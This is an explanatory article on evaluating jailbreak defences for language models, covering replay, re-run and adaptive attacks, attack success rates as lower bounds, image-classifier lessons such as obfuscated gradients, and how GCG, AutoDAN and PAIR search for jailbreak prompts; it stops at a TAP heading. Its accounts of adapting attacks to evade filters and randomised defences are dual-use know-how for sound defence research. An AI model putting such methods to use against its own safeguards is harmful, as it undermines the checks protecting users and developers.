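# Testing jailbreak defences by re-running GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP: how the evaluations are built and where they mislead

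## What is compared when a defence is tested

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as drafting a phishing email. Since 2023, researchers have published programs that search for such prompts automatically, and many defences against them. A defence is anything added to a model to stop jailbreaks. To test one, researchers usually attack the same model with and without it and compare how often the attacks succeed. Four attack programs from 2023 recur in these tests. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters to append to a request, and AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to generate variants of a readable prompt. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a second language model writes and rewrites the prompt.

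Testing a defence normally produces two percentages, the attack's success rate without the defence and its success rate with it. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for jailbreaks, reported that GCG succeeded on 80% of requests against the open model Vicuna and on 4% once a defence named SmoothLLM was added. How to interpret that drop depends on where the prompts in the second test came from. Chao and colleagues reused, unchanged, the prompts GCG had found against the undefended model, and did not search for new ones that could get past SmoothLLM.

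### The parts of a test

The target model is the language model under attack, with or without a defence. Researchers attack it on a fixed list of goals, each of which is one harmful request. JailbreakBench has 100 goals, and HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510. An attack turns a goal into a prompt, the target model responds, and a judge (a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person) decides whether the response counts as a success. *HarmBench* uses a classifier as the judge.

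The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals for which the judge reports a success. For an attack $a$, a system $S$ and goals $g_1,\dots,g_n$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(a,S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\big(S(a(g_i)),\,g_i\big),$$

where $a(g_i)$ is the prompt that the attack produces for goal $g_i$, $S(\cdot)$ is the system's response, and $J$ is 1 if the judge accepts the response as a success and 0 otherwise.

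The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because the rate is a fraction of goals, not of attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attacker who sends fifty prompts for one goal and succeeds with one of them may score one out of one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists the versions in use: some papers average over all attempts at a goal, some count the goal if any attempt succeeds, and others count it if any of several attack variants succeeds. Two rates are comparable only if they use the same version, goals and judge.

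A test also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing image classifiers, argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Threat models for language models differ mainly in the attacker's access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish an attacker who has the model's weights and can compute gradients, one who sees the output probabilities, and one who sees only the generated text. The threat model also includes the attack budget, which is the number of queries, optimisation steps, restarts and sampled responses the attacker may use. Budgets vary widely between attacks. In the JailbreakBench runs on Vicuna, GCG used about 256,000 queries per goal and PAIR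 used an average of 34.

### Kinds of defence

Most defences belong to one of four kinds. Further training changes the model's weights so that it refuses adversarial prompts. In R2D2, the method of Mazeika and colleagues, the training prompts come from GCG, which keeps updating them as the model changes. A system prompt is text that the deployer places ahead of the user's message, in this case to keep the model from complying with harmful requests. An input change alters the user's prompt before the model reads it. SmoothLLM, for example, makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and combines the model's answers. A filter is a separate check that blocks suspicious prompts or responses. A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model rates as very improbable, which includes most strings produced by GCG.

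Any of these can stop a given prompt without removing the weakness behind it. A string produced by GCG may stop working when SmoothLLM replaces a tenth of its characters, while a different prompt for the same goal still works despite such replacements. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem for image classifiers that transform their input first. A defended classifier can look robust to attacks made for the original one merely because different inputs fool it.

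### Replay, re-run and adapted attacks

Papers describe three different experiments in much the same words, and "we evaluated our defence against GCG" is true of all three. The experiments differ in which system the attacker searched against and whether the attacker changed the search.

In a replay test, researchers take the saved outputs of an earlier attack, called artefacts, and send them unchanged to the defended system. Usually the artefacts are finished prompts from an attack on the same model without the defence. This is also called static or transfer evaluation. The attacker learns nothing about the defence because the search has already ended. Replay takes little compute, since it needs one response per prompt and no new search, and anyone with the same artefacts can repeat it. Chao and colleagues used it for the defence results in JailbreakBench. They call it possibly the simplest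 type of evaluation and warn that more sophisticated techniques might raise the success rates.

A re-run attack starts the same algorithm again with the defended system as its target, so the algorithm receives its usual feedback from that system. GCG uses the changes in the defended model's output probabilities after each edit to the string, while PAIR uses the system's replies and their scores. When Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 this way, GCG reached an ASR of 5.9%, against 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, and its optimisation could not reduce the loss much. This is better evidence than a replay would have been, but R2D2's training targeted GCG in particular, and the improvement was smaller under PAIR and TAP. Re-running an attack can also miss a defence's weaknesses. GCG's objective has no term for fluency, so a new run against a model behind a perplexity filter will mostly produce more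 strings of the kind the filter rejects.

In an adapted attack, which papers call adaptive, the attacker studies the design of the defence as well as its responses and changes the search to suit it. The search might penalise improbable text to get past a perplexity filter, look for a prompt that works across many random draws if the defence randomly changes the input, or use a detector's score as feedback. Carlini and colleagues normally assume that the attacker knows the design, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works, apart from a small, replaceable secret such as a key. A re-run attack has no settled name and is easy to mistake for an adaptive one, because its algorithm also responds to the defended system. Nasr and colleagues class both fixed prompts and generic, unmodified runs of GCG or TAP as non-adaptive.

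Some evidence of how much the choice of attack matters comes from a neighbouring problem, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that small adaptations defeated many defences that had done well on Google DeepMind's static test set. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static attack with the best adaptive attack against each of several defences. Averaged over the defences, the adaptive attacks raised the ASR from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison used 40 vulnerable cases for each model, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources.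 The direction of the change is therefore more informative than the levels.

An adapted attack does not always score higher than a static one. In *AutoDojo* (2026), also a prompt-injection benchmark, the automated search scored below the old static attack on a number of defences. Most of these defences were weak, and blunt commands defeat weak defences more often than subtle commands do. The search also scored lower on a few robust defences because it was designed to start from existing attacks but not to return any of them unchanged. If it had been allowed to, its score could never have fallen below theirs.

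### Why an attack success rate is a lower bound

A user of a defence wants to know how it will fare against the best attack that someone might bring. Call this the worst-case ASR. If $A$ is the set of attacks that the threat model allows, then

$$W(S)=\max_{a\in A}\mathrm{ASR}(a,S).$$

No experiment observes $W$, since nobody can run every attack in $A$. But whichever attack the researchers did run is a member of $A$, and no member of a set exceeds the maximum. So, apart from sampling noise and judge error,

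$$\mathrm{ASR}(a,S)\le W(S).$$

A replay test also sets a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate, because a real attacker can paste in old prompts too. Chao and colleagues say that attacks transferred from the undefended model give only a lower bound. The bound holds only if the attack stays within the threat model. A GCG run that needs the model's gradients sets no bound for an attacker who has only a chat window, unless the resulting prompts also work there.

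The reasoning comes from work on image classifiers. Uesato and colleagues define adversarial risk as the average loss when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every input. They observe that any actual adversary gives a lower bound on this risk, and they call the gap between the true and measured risk the model's obscurity to that adversary. Ordinary test accuracy has no equivalent gap, because accuracy on a random sample is an unbiased estimate that gets closer to the truth as the sample grows. Testing an attack on 10,000 goals instead of 100 reduces the sampling noise but not the gap, which only a better attack can reduce.

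One working prompt proves that a goal is reachable. When a search finds none, the reason may be the defence, the budget or a badly chosen setting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an empirical evaluation can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust.

Researchers who have run several attacks can tighten the bound by counting a goal as reached if any attack reached it. Carlini and colleagues recommend this example-by-example count over a separate average for each attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even within PAIR, the best single configuration missed goals that other configurations reached. The combined count is still a lower bound, as long as the budget covers all the runs.

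### The difference of two lower bounds

A gain in robustness is a difference. Let $M$ be the bare model and $M_D$ the defended one. The quantity of interest is the true gain, $W(M)-W(M_D)$. Papers report the difference between two measured rates. Write $s_0$ for the amount by which the measured rate on the bare model falls short of its worst case, and $s_D$ for the same shortfall on the defended model; neither is negative. Then

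$$\text{reported gain}=\big(W(M)-s_0\big)-\big(W(M_D)-s_D\big)=\text{true gain}+(s_D-s_0).$$

The reported gain is too large if the attack falls further short on the defended model than on the bare one, and too small if the reverse is true. An experimenter who knows neither shortfall cannot tell which error has occurred, so in general the reported gain is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true gain. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) holds that non-adaptive evaluation systematically overestimates robustness. This follows for the attack success rate on the defended model, because the measured rate is a lower bound on the true rate. The gain only tends to be overestimated, though the tendency is strong in replay tests, where the attacker fitted the prompts to the bare model, making $s_0$ small, and made no attempt to reduce $s_D$.

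In the JailbreakBench results for Llama 2 7B Chat, the measured benefit of the Erase-and-Check defence depends heavily on the attack used. Erase-and-Check removes tokens from the prompt and has a safety classifier inspect what remains. When attack prompts were replayed against it, GCG's success rate fell from 3% without the defence to 1% with it, a reduction of 2 points. The success rate of an attack that combines a hand-written template with random search fell from 90% to 25%, a reduction of 65 points. GCG showed little benefit because it had few successes for the defence to prevent, and its 3% on the undefended model was at least 87 points below the worst case. The 65-point figure doesn't bound the true reduction either, because the 25% comes from replayed prompts and how far it falls below the worst case is unknown.

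One situation is better behaved. No success rate exceeds 100%, so $W(M)\le 1$, and the defended model's worst case is at least its measured rate. Subtracting gives

$$\text{true gain}\le 1-\mathrm{ASR}(M_D)=\text{reported gain}+\big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(M)\big).$$

When the attack succeeds on nearly every goal without the defence, the last term is close to zero, and the reported gain is roughly an upper bound on the true gain. This is the case in many papers, because they start from a model that is easy to jailbreak.

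### An invented example with 100 goals

Suppose a team tests a new defence on 100 goals, with one attack algorithm, the same budget throughout and a judge that makes no mistakes. The figures are made up.

| Test | Goals reached | Reported gain (points) | Most the true gain can be (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 90 | – | – |
| Defended model, replay test | 5 | 85 | 95 |
| Defended model, re-run attack | 30 | 60 | 70 |
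| Defended model, adapted attack | 70 | 20 | 30 |

If the attack algorithm succeeds on 90 of 100 goals against the undefended model, an attacker within the threat model can reach at least those 90. The other ten may be impossible for any such attacker to reach, or the algorithm may have missed them.

The team can report the 5 as the number of prompts that work on the defended model, out of those found against the bare model, one for each goal. This is useful to a deployer whose main worry is people copying published jailbreaks. The team would be wrong to write that the defence reduces jailbreaks from 90% to 5%, because the test measured only how old prompts perform, not what attackers could achieve against the defended model.

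The count of 30 supports the claim that the unmodified algorithm, run against the defended model with the same budget, reaches 30 goals. It also corrects the replay result, since at least 25 goals that had looked safe could be reached by running the same algorithm's search again on the defended model.

With the adapted attack's count of 70, the sentence becomes "an attacker who knows this defence can reach at least 70 of these goals". If the re-run attack reached three goals that the adapted attack missed, the team should write 73. If the count stays at 70, the worst case is between 70 and 100 goals for the defended model and between 90 and 100 for the bare model. The true gain is then at most 30 points, and the counts alone do not rule out a loss of up to 10, which would mean that the defence had opened weaknesses the bare model lacked. The reported gain of 20 points lies inside that range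 and is neither an upper nor a lower limit. The team can say only that its best attack on the defended model reached 20 fewer goals than its attack on the bare one.

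## What image-classifier research learned about testing defences, 2017–2024

Researchers had spent years testing defences on a simpler problem, image classification, before the first automated jailbreaks appeared. An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, and an adversarial example is a picture altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. By 2022 researchers had proposed hundreds of defences, but only a handful had held up, as Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues note in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). The others had looked robust because their developers had tested them with attacks too weak to find adversarial examples that existed.

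In this work, "slightly" means that the attacker may submit any $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original image $x$. Under the most common distance measure, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1. A common limit for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 0.031. Many papers report robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, for the same reason that a measured ASR is a lower bound.

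Most attacks follow a gradient. The attacker picks a loss $L(x,y)$ that is large when the classifier does not give the correct label $y$, and the gradient of the loss shows how to change each pixel to raise it fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{normalize}(\nabla_{x} L(x_i,y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj moves the image back inside the permitted distance.

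### Ten detectors broken in 2017

Some early defences tried to detect adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all ten. For two of the detectors, the results depended heavily on which system the attacker searched against.

Grosse and colleagues had retrained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner first ran a replay test, sending the retrained classifier adversarial examples made for the original one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5% of them. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm on the retrained classifier. The attack succeeded on every image, and the average distance between the adversarial image and the original rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

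Gong and colleagues had put their detector in a separate network, which caught 98% of the replayed examples. Here the attack needed adapting, because it had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single function with $N+1$ classes:

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & i\le N\\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

$Z_F$ is the classifier's scores and $Z_D$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. If the largest classifier score is positive, a positive $Z_D$ makes the extra class outscore all the others, so any image that $G$ puts in an ordinary class has also passed the detector. The attack on $G$ succeeded every time, at an average distance of 2.31. The form of $G$ matters because it keeps the loss on a steady scale for the search. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much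 more robust than it was.

Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, five added no robustness against attacks tailored to them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. They also replayed attacks made without knowledge of the detector, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. A later paper by Carlini and colleagues says that Carlini and Wagner regretted not making this purpose explicit. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that attacks designed for several combined detectors defeated them with small changes to the image, and that the combinations were not significantly harder to beat than their parts.

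### Obfuscated gradients

A defence can make a gradient search fail without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of eight levels before the classifier reads the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, and the experimenter records a failed attack. But larger changes within the permitted distance can move pixels to the next level, and some combination of them may still fool the classifier.

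In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this effect and described three causes. A step that has no derivative, or is numerically unstable, leaves the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness in the defence makes the gradient differ between runs. A very long computation, such as an optimisation loop that cleans each image, can make the gradient shrink towards zero or grow extremely large.

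For a step without a usable gradient, they substitute a differentiable stand-in. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the network on the image, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the pixels. Their method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), keeps the real defence on the forward pass and swaps in a similar, differentiable function on the backward pass only. Many defences clean the image with a preprocessor $g$ whose output is close to its input. For these the stand-in can simply be the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

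$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the search needs more steps. Using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes worked far less well against one defence and did not work at all against another.

For a randomised defence the remedy is to average. A gradient from one random draw may point in a direction that the next draw makes useless. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) looks for an image that works across the whole distribution $T$ of random changes, and estimates the gradient from $n$ draws:

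$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Xie and colleagues' defence, for example, resized and padded each image at random. The strongest attack they tried used a small fixed set of random patterns and left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues used EOT to bring accuracy down to 0%.

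Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose authors claimed robustness, without a mathematical proof, against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, succeeding 45% of the time. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. The stronger of these kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

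One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. Its developers reported 80% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training, against about 50% for adversarial training alone. Under BPDA, the combination's accuracy fell to 30%, about 20 percentage points below adversarial training alone, because the developers had trained the model against a weak attack and it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

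### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

Researchers responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence paper in 2017 included an attack designed for its own defence, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke them all, although most had been tested with such attacks. Most added no robustness over a baseline model. Tramèr and colleagues picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so this result does not estimate the failure rate of defences in general. But they reported on every defence they picked, so the result does not leave out failed attacks.

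Researchers proposing defences had often tested them with an attack that beat an earlier defence, without considering what their own defence required. Others had optimised a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so an attack could reach the best possible value and still leave the label correct. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Their attacks were simpler than the original ones and stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. In some cases, a search that used only the model's outputs worked better than one that used gradients.

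*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences it studied. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) later tested how well language-model agents could do this work. An agent broke 75% of image defences when their code was simplified for easy analysis, but only 13% when it had to work with the original research code. Much of the difficulty lay in finding the relevant lines among thousands of irrelevant ones. The agents tested date from early 2025.

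### Sanity checks for a failed attack

When an attack fails, its results may contain signs that the search was at fault. Carlini and colleagues list several checks for results that a working attack could not produce.

A larger perturbation budget should never lower the ASR. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.03 can still make any change that was allowed at 0.02, so if the ASR falls, the search is missing examples that exist. More search steps should not lower the ASR either, and if doubling them raises it, the original search stopped too early.

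An attack with no limit on the size of the change should succeed on 100% of images, since the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class. Even with a limit of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, on which no classifier can do better than guessing.

The attack must also work on a copy of the model without the defence. Researchers often change several things when they build a defence, and only some of those changes are meant to provide security. If the attack still fails after they remove the protective parts, something else is blocking it. With a randomised defence, they can fix the random draw and check that the attack succeeds in that easier setting.

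Finally, an attacker with more access should do at least as well as one with less. The thermometer-encoding paper failed this check, because its own attack, with full access to the model, left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples copied from another model lowered it to 67%. Carlini and colleagues stress that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item.

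### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more direct check, the binarization test. They modify the defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the original attack finds it.

In one test of an attack, researchers make altered copies of each test image, some well inside the permitted distance and others exactly at its edge. They run both groups through the defended network up to its last layer, and train a new last layer to tell the groups apart. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the original image falls in the inner class and every edge copy is an adversarial example for it. The attack's score is the share of these modified classifiers that it fools, and the researchers set the pass mark at 0.95. To gauge how hard the test is, they also try random guessing, using about as many samples as the attack makes queries.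 An attack that does not score well above guessing is very probably a poor one.

They applied the test to thirteen published evaluations that had all overestimated robustness, and it flagged eleven. The lowest score they describe was 0.04, for Sarkar and colleagues' evaluation of a defence that nobody had yet broken. The evaluation's code let some of the network's internal statistics keep changing during the attack. Freezing those statistics and using 75 search steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0 and cut robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

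The test missed two of the thirteen flawed evaluations. In one, the attack pushed images away from the classifier's predicted label even when that label was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test could not expose this flaw because its modified classifiers make no mistakes on the original images. For the other evaluation, the test was too easy. Four of the improved attacks also scored below the pass mark even though they broke their defences. A low score therefore shows that a failed attack is poor evidence of robustness, but not how robust the defence is. Because all thirteen evaluations were flawed, the result is little help in estimating how often the test would flag a sound one.

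### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for faults in the search itself. They defined six indicators, which detect the following problems:

- the gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it;
- the loss varies sharply between almost identical images;
- the search found an adversarial example along the way but did not return it;
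- the loss was still improving in the last few steps;
- the attack fooled a substitute model but not the defended one;
- the attack failed even without a limit on the change.

BPDA and averaging address the first two problems, and correcting the code or running the search for longer addresses the next two. The last two require a new loss function, or a substitute model that includes the whole defence, and Pintor and colleagues could not automate either fix. Failure to return a successful image turned out to be a widespread bug. In four popular attack libraries, the PGD code returned the final image even when only an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

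They re-tested seven defences, most of them already known to have faulty evaluations, on 100 images each.

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Numerically unusable gradient | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Noisy loss, unreturned successes | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Noisy loss, unfinished search | 32% | 0% |
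| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 search steps | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | Unfinished search | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack made for the undefended model | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished search | 75% | 3% |

No indicator was triggered in two sound evaluations, one of an undefended model with 0% robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained model with 48%. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known types of bugs but cannot show that no bugs remain.

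### Sabre: one line of code

These checks had existed for years when the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted a paper on a defence called Sabre in 2024. Sabre filters noise out of an input before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. The paper reported an attack success rate of 11% on CIFAR-10, against 29% for the best existing defence.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out results in the Sabre paper that a correct test could not have produced. One was an accuracy of about 93% at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image plain grey. Another was an accuracy on a speech dataset that rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD. The cause was a misuse of BPDA. Sabre's filter already had a useful gradient, but the evaluation code replaced it with a much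 worse stand-in. Changing one line to remove the stand-in raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 to 100%. On MNIST the same correction cut accuracy to below 5%, and increasing the attack from 7 steps to 100 cut it to 0%.

The Sabre team accepted that the break worked and released three more versions of the code. Carlini broke each one on CIFAR-10 with another one-line change. One version included a rounding step whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. The next version had a gradient of zero everywhere, and the defence appeared to keep 90% accuracy.

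In their reply, the Sabre team said that the filter also removes noise from ordinary inputs, which could explain the higher accuracy under attack. They agreed that the limit at 0.5 is sound in theory, but said it doesn't guarantee that any attack would find such images. That is true, which is why an attack's failure there isn't evidence of robustness. They had taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed against Sabre to future work. They also placed attacks that ignore gradients outside their threat model, but Carlini replied that anyone who can compute a gradient can choose not to use it.

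### Why images could have a standard attack

While some researchers were breaking defences one at a time, others looked for an attack that anyone could run without expert tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. AutoAttack counts a classifier as fooled on an image if any of the four succeeds. The variety helps because an attack that does well on one classifier can fail badly on another, and two attacks with similar average success rates often succeed on different images.

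AutoAttack became the standard test for *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. For each model, the leaderboard lists accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known figure. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

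A fixed set of attacks has the weakness that Tramèr and colleagues described. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoAttack's two PGD variants on the defences in the table above. On k-Winners-Take-All, the variants left accuracy at 35% and 28%, compared with 9% for the corrected attack. On JPEG compression, the variants could only transfer examples from the undefended model, and accuracy stayed at 51% and 70%, compared with 1% for the corrected attack. Croce and Hein themselves regard AutoAttack as a complement to adaptive attacks, not a replacement.

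It works this well because image classification meets two conditions. First, the permitted changes form a small, exactly defined set around each image, which is the same for every model, and an attack succeeds if the model gives a wrong label. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is narrow and does not closely match real attackers, but they defend it because its precision makes careful work possible. Second, image classifiers usually have reliable gradients. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so unless a defence obscures the gradient, small steps along it lead steadily towards an adversarial example, and the same settings can work for many models.

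Unlike the perturbed images used in classifier research, a jailbreak may be any text of any length and need not stay close to an original prompt. Text also consists of discrete tokens, so a gradient can only suggest which replacement to try. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial problems for language models are less clearly defined than those for images, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Chao and colleagues cite RobustBench as the unified platform that image research had. Nasr and colleagues, however, observe that most tests of language-model defences have dropped strong adaptive attacks, and that many rely on fixed collections of old prompts.

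## Four automated attacks of 2023 and what each leaves to reuse

The prompts in these collections come from earlier searches, and how well they work on a new system depends partly on how they were found. GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP all propose candidate prompts, score them on the target model and keep the better ones, repeating until one succeeds or they reach a fixed limit. GCG and AutoDAN score a candidate by the probability the model gives to a chosen reply, which in practice requires a copy of the model. PAIR and TAP need only the model's replies.

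### GCG

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG. The attack appends a suffix of tokens (the word fragments and symbols that a language model processes) to the request, and its search changes only that suffix.

A search needs a score that can improve gradually. A judge's verdict cannot, because the model refuses almost every early candidate. GCG therefore scores a suffix by how likely the model is to open its reply with a fixed sentence that agrees to the request and repeats it. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt and $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ are the $H$ tokens of that opening, the loss is

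$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p\big(x^\star_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}\big)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p\big(x^\star_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n},\,x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1}\big).$$

A lower loss means the model is more likely to produce the target opening, and Zou and colleagues expect a model that has begun this way to go on and answer. They considered targeting a complete harmful answer, but that target is too narrow because many other answers would also count. Targeting only the first word is too loose because a suffix could produce it by telling the model to forget the request and do something harmless. The opening sentence is only a proxy for success, since a model can begin with it and then refuse.

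At each step, GCG computes the gradient of the loss for every position in the suffix. Because tokens are discrete, the gradient only estimates the effect of a swap. GCG therefore lists the most promising replacements for each position, draws a random batch of single swaps from the lists, and runs the model on each to measure the actual loss. The swap with the lowest loss gives the new suffix. Zou and colleagues tried 512 swaps per step for 500 steps, or about 256,000 evaluations. An older method, AutoPrompt, differs mainly in choosing one position before it compares replacements. With the same number of evaluations per step, GCG got Vicuna 7B to produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

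Basic GCG runs for the full number of steps without checking whether it has succeeded, then returns the last suffix, which may not be the best one it found. Pintor and colleagues found a similar fault in popular PGD code. Zou and colleagues instead kept the suffix with the lowest loss for their experiments on other models.

GCG can also optimise one suffix for many goals and several models. It sums the losses and gradients, starting with a single goal and adding the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. This produces a universal suffix, which anyone can append to a new request without further searching. Zou and colleagues optimised one on 25 goals for Llama 2 7B Chat, and it succeeded on 88% of those goals and 84% of 100 new ones. When GCG searched separately for each of 100 goals, it succeeded on only 56%. The sets of goals were not identical, but the gap is wide enough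 to show that a reused suffix can outperform a fresh search.

### AutoDAN

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so they are easy to filter out. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) keeps GCG's loss but searches over readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates a population of candidates. GPT-4 creates the starting population by rewriting one jailbreak prompt, which internet users had written by hand, into variants with the same general meaning.

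A prompt's fitness is its negative loss. AutoDAN computes no gradients, so it needs only the probability that the target assigns to the chosen opening, though Liu and colleagues present it as an attack on open-weight models.

AutoDAN searches over both words and whole sentences. At the word level, it scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, and tends to replace words with higher-scoring synonyms. At the sentence level, it carries the fittest prompts unchanged into the next round. It fills the remaining places by choosing parent prompts, favouring fitter ones, and exchanging sentences between them. Occasionally GPT-4 rewords one of the results. The search ends when the target model's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, or after 100 iterations, and returns the fittest prompt. Because the stopping rule checks only for these phrases, the search can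 end on an off-topic reply.

Part of AutoDAN's strength comes from its handwritten starting prompt. On its own, that prompt succeeded on 34% of goals against Vicuna 7B and 2% against Llama 2 7B Chat, while the full attack reached 98% and 61%. Liu and colleagues also ran a simpler version of the genetic search on Llama 2. It reached 27% when it started from an ordinary instruction of similar length and 42% when it started from the handwritten prompt.

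### PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which replaces the loss and the gradient with a second language model, the attacker. The attacker's instructions state the goal, suggest a style of persuasion and give examples. The attacker writes a candidate prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the pair counts as a jailbreak. If it does, PAIR returns the prompt and stops. If not, PAIR adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes an assessment of what to improve and a new prompt. The target sees each prompt without the earlier ones.

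PAIR runs many such conversations in parallel. The recommended setting is 30 conversations of at most three rounds, or at most 90 prompts to the target. Chao, Robey and colleagues kept the conversations short because most successes came on the first or second attempt, and because the attacker began to repeat itself in very long conversations. PAIR therefore tries a wide range of ideas but does little to refine them. When it is re-run on a defended system, the attacker can revise its prompt only twice per conversation in response to the defence.

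PAIR's success rate also depends on the attacker model and its instructions. Against Vicuna 13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals with the open model Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao, Robey and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training held it back, and that open models made it easier to enforce the required output format. In another comparison, removing the examples from the attacker's instructions lowered the rate from 93% to 76%. Two teams that report PAIR results can therefore have used attacks of quite different strength.

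### TAP

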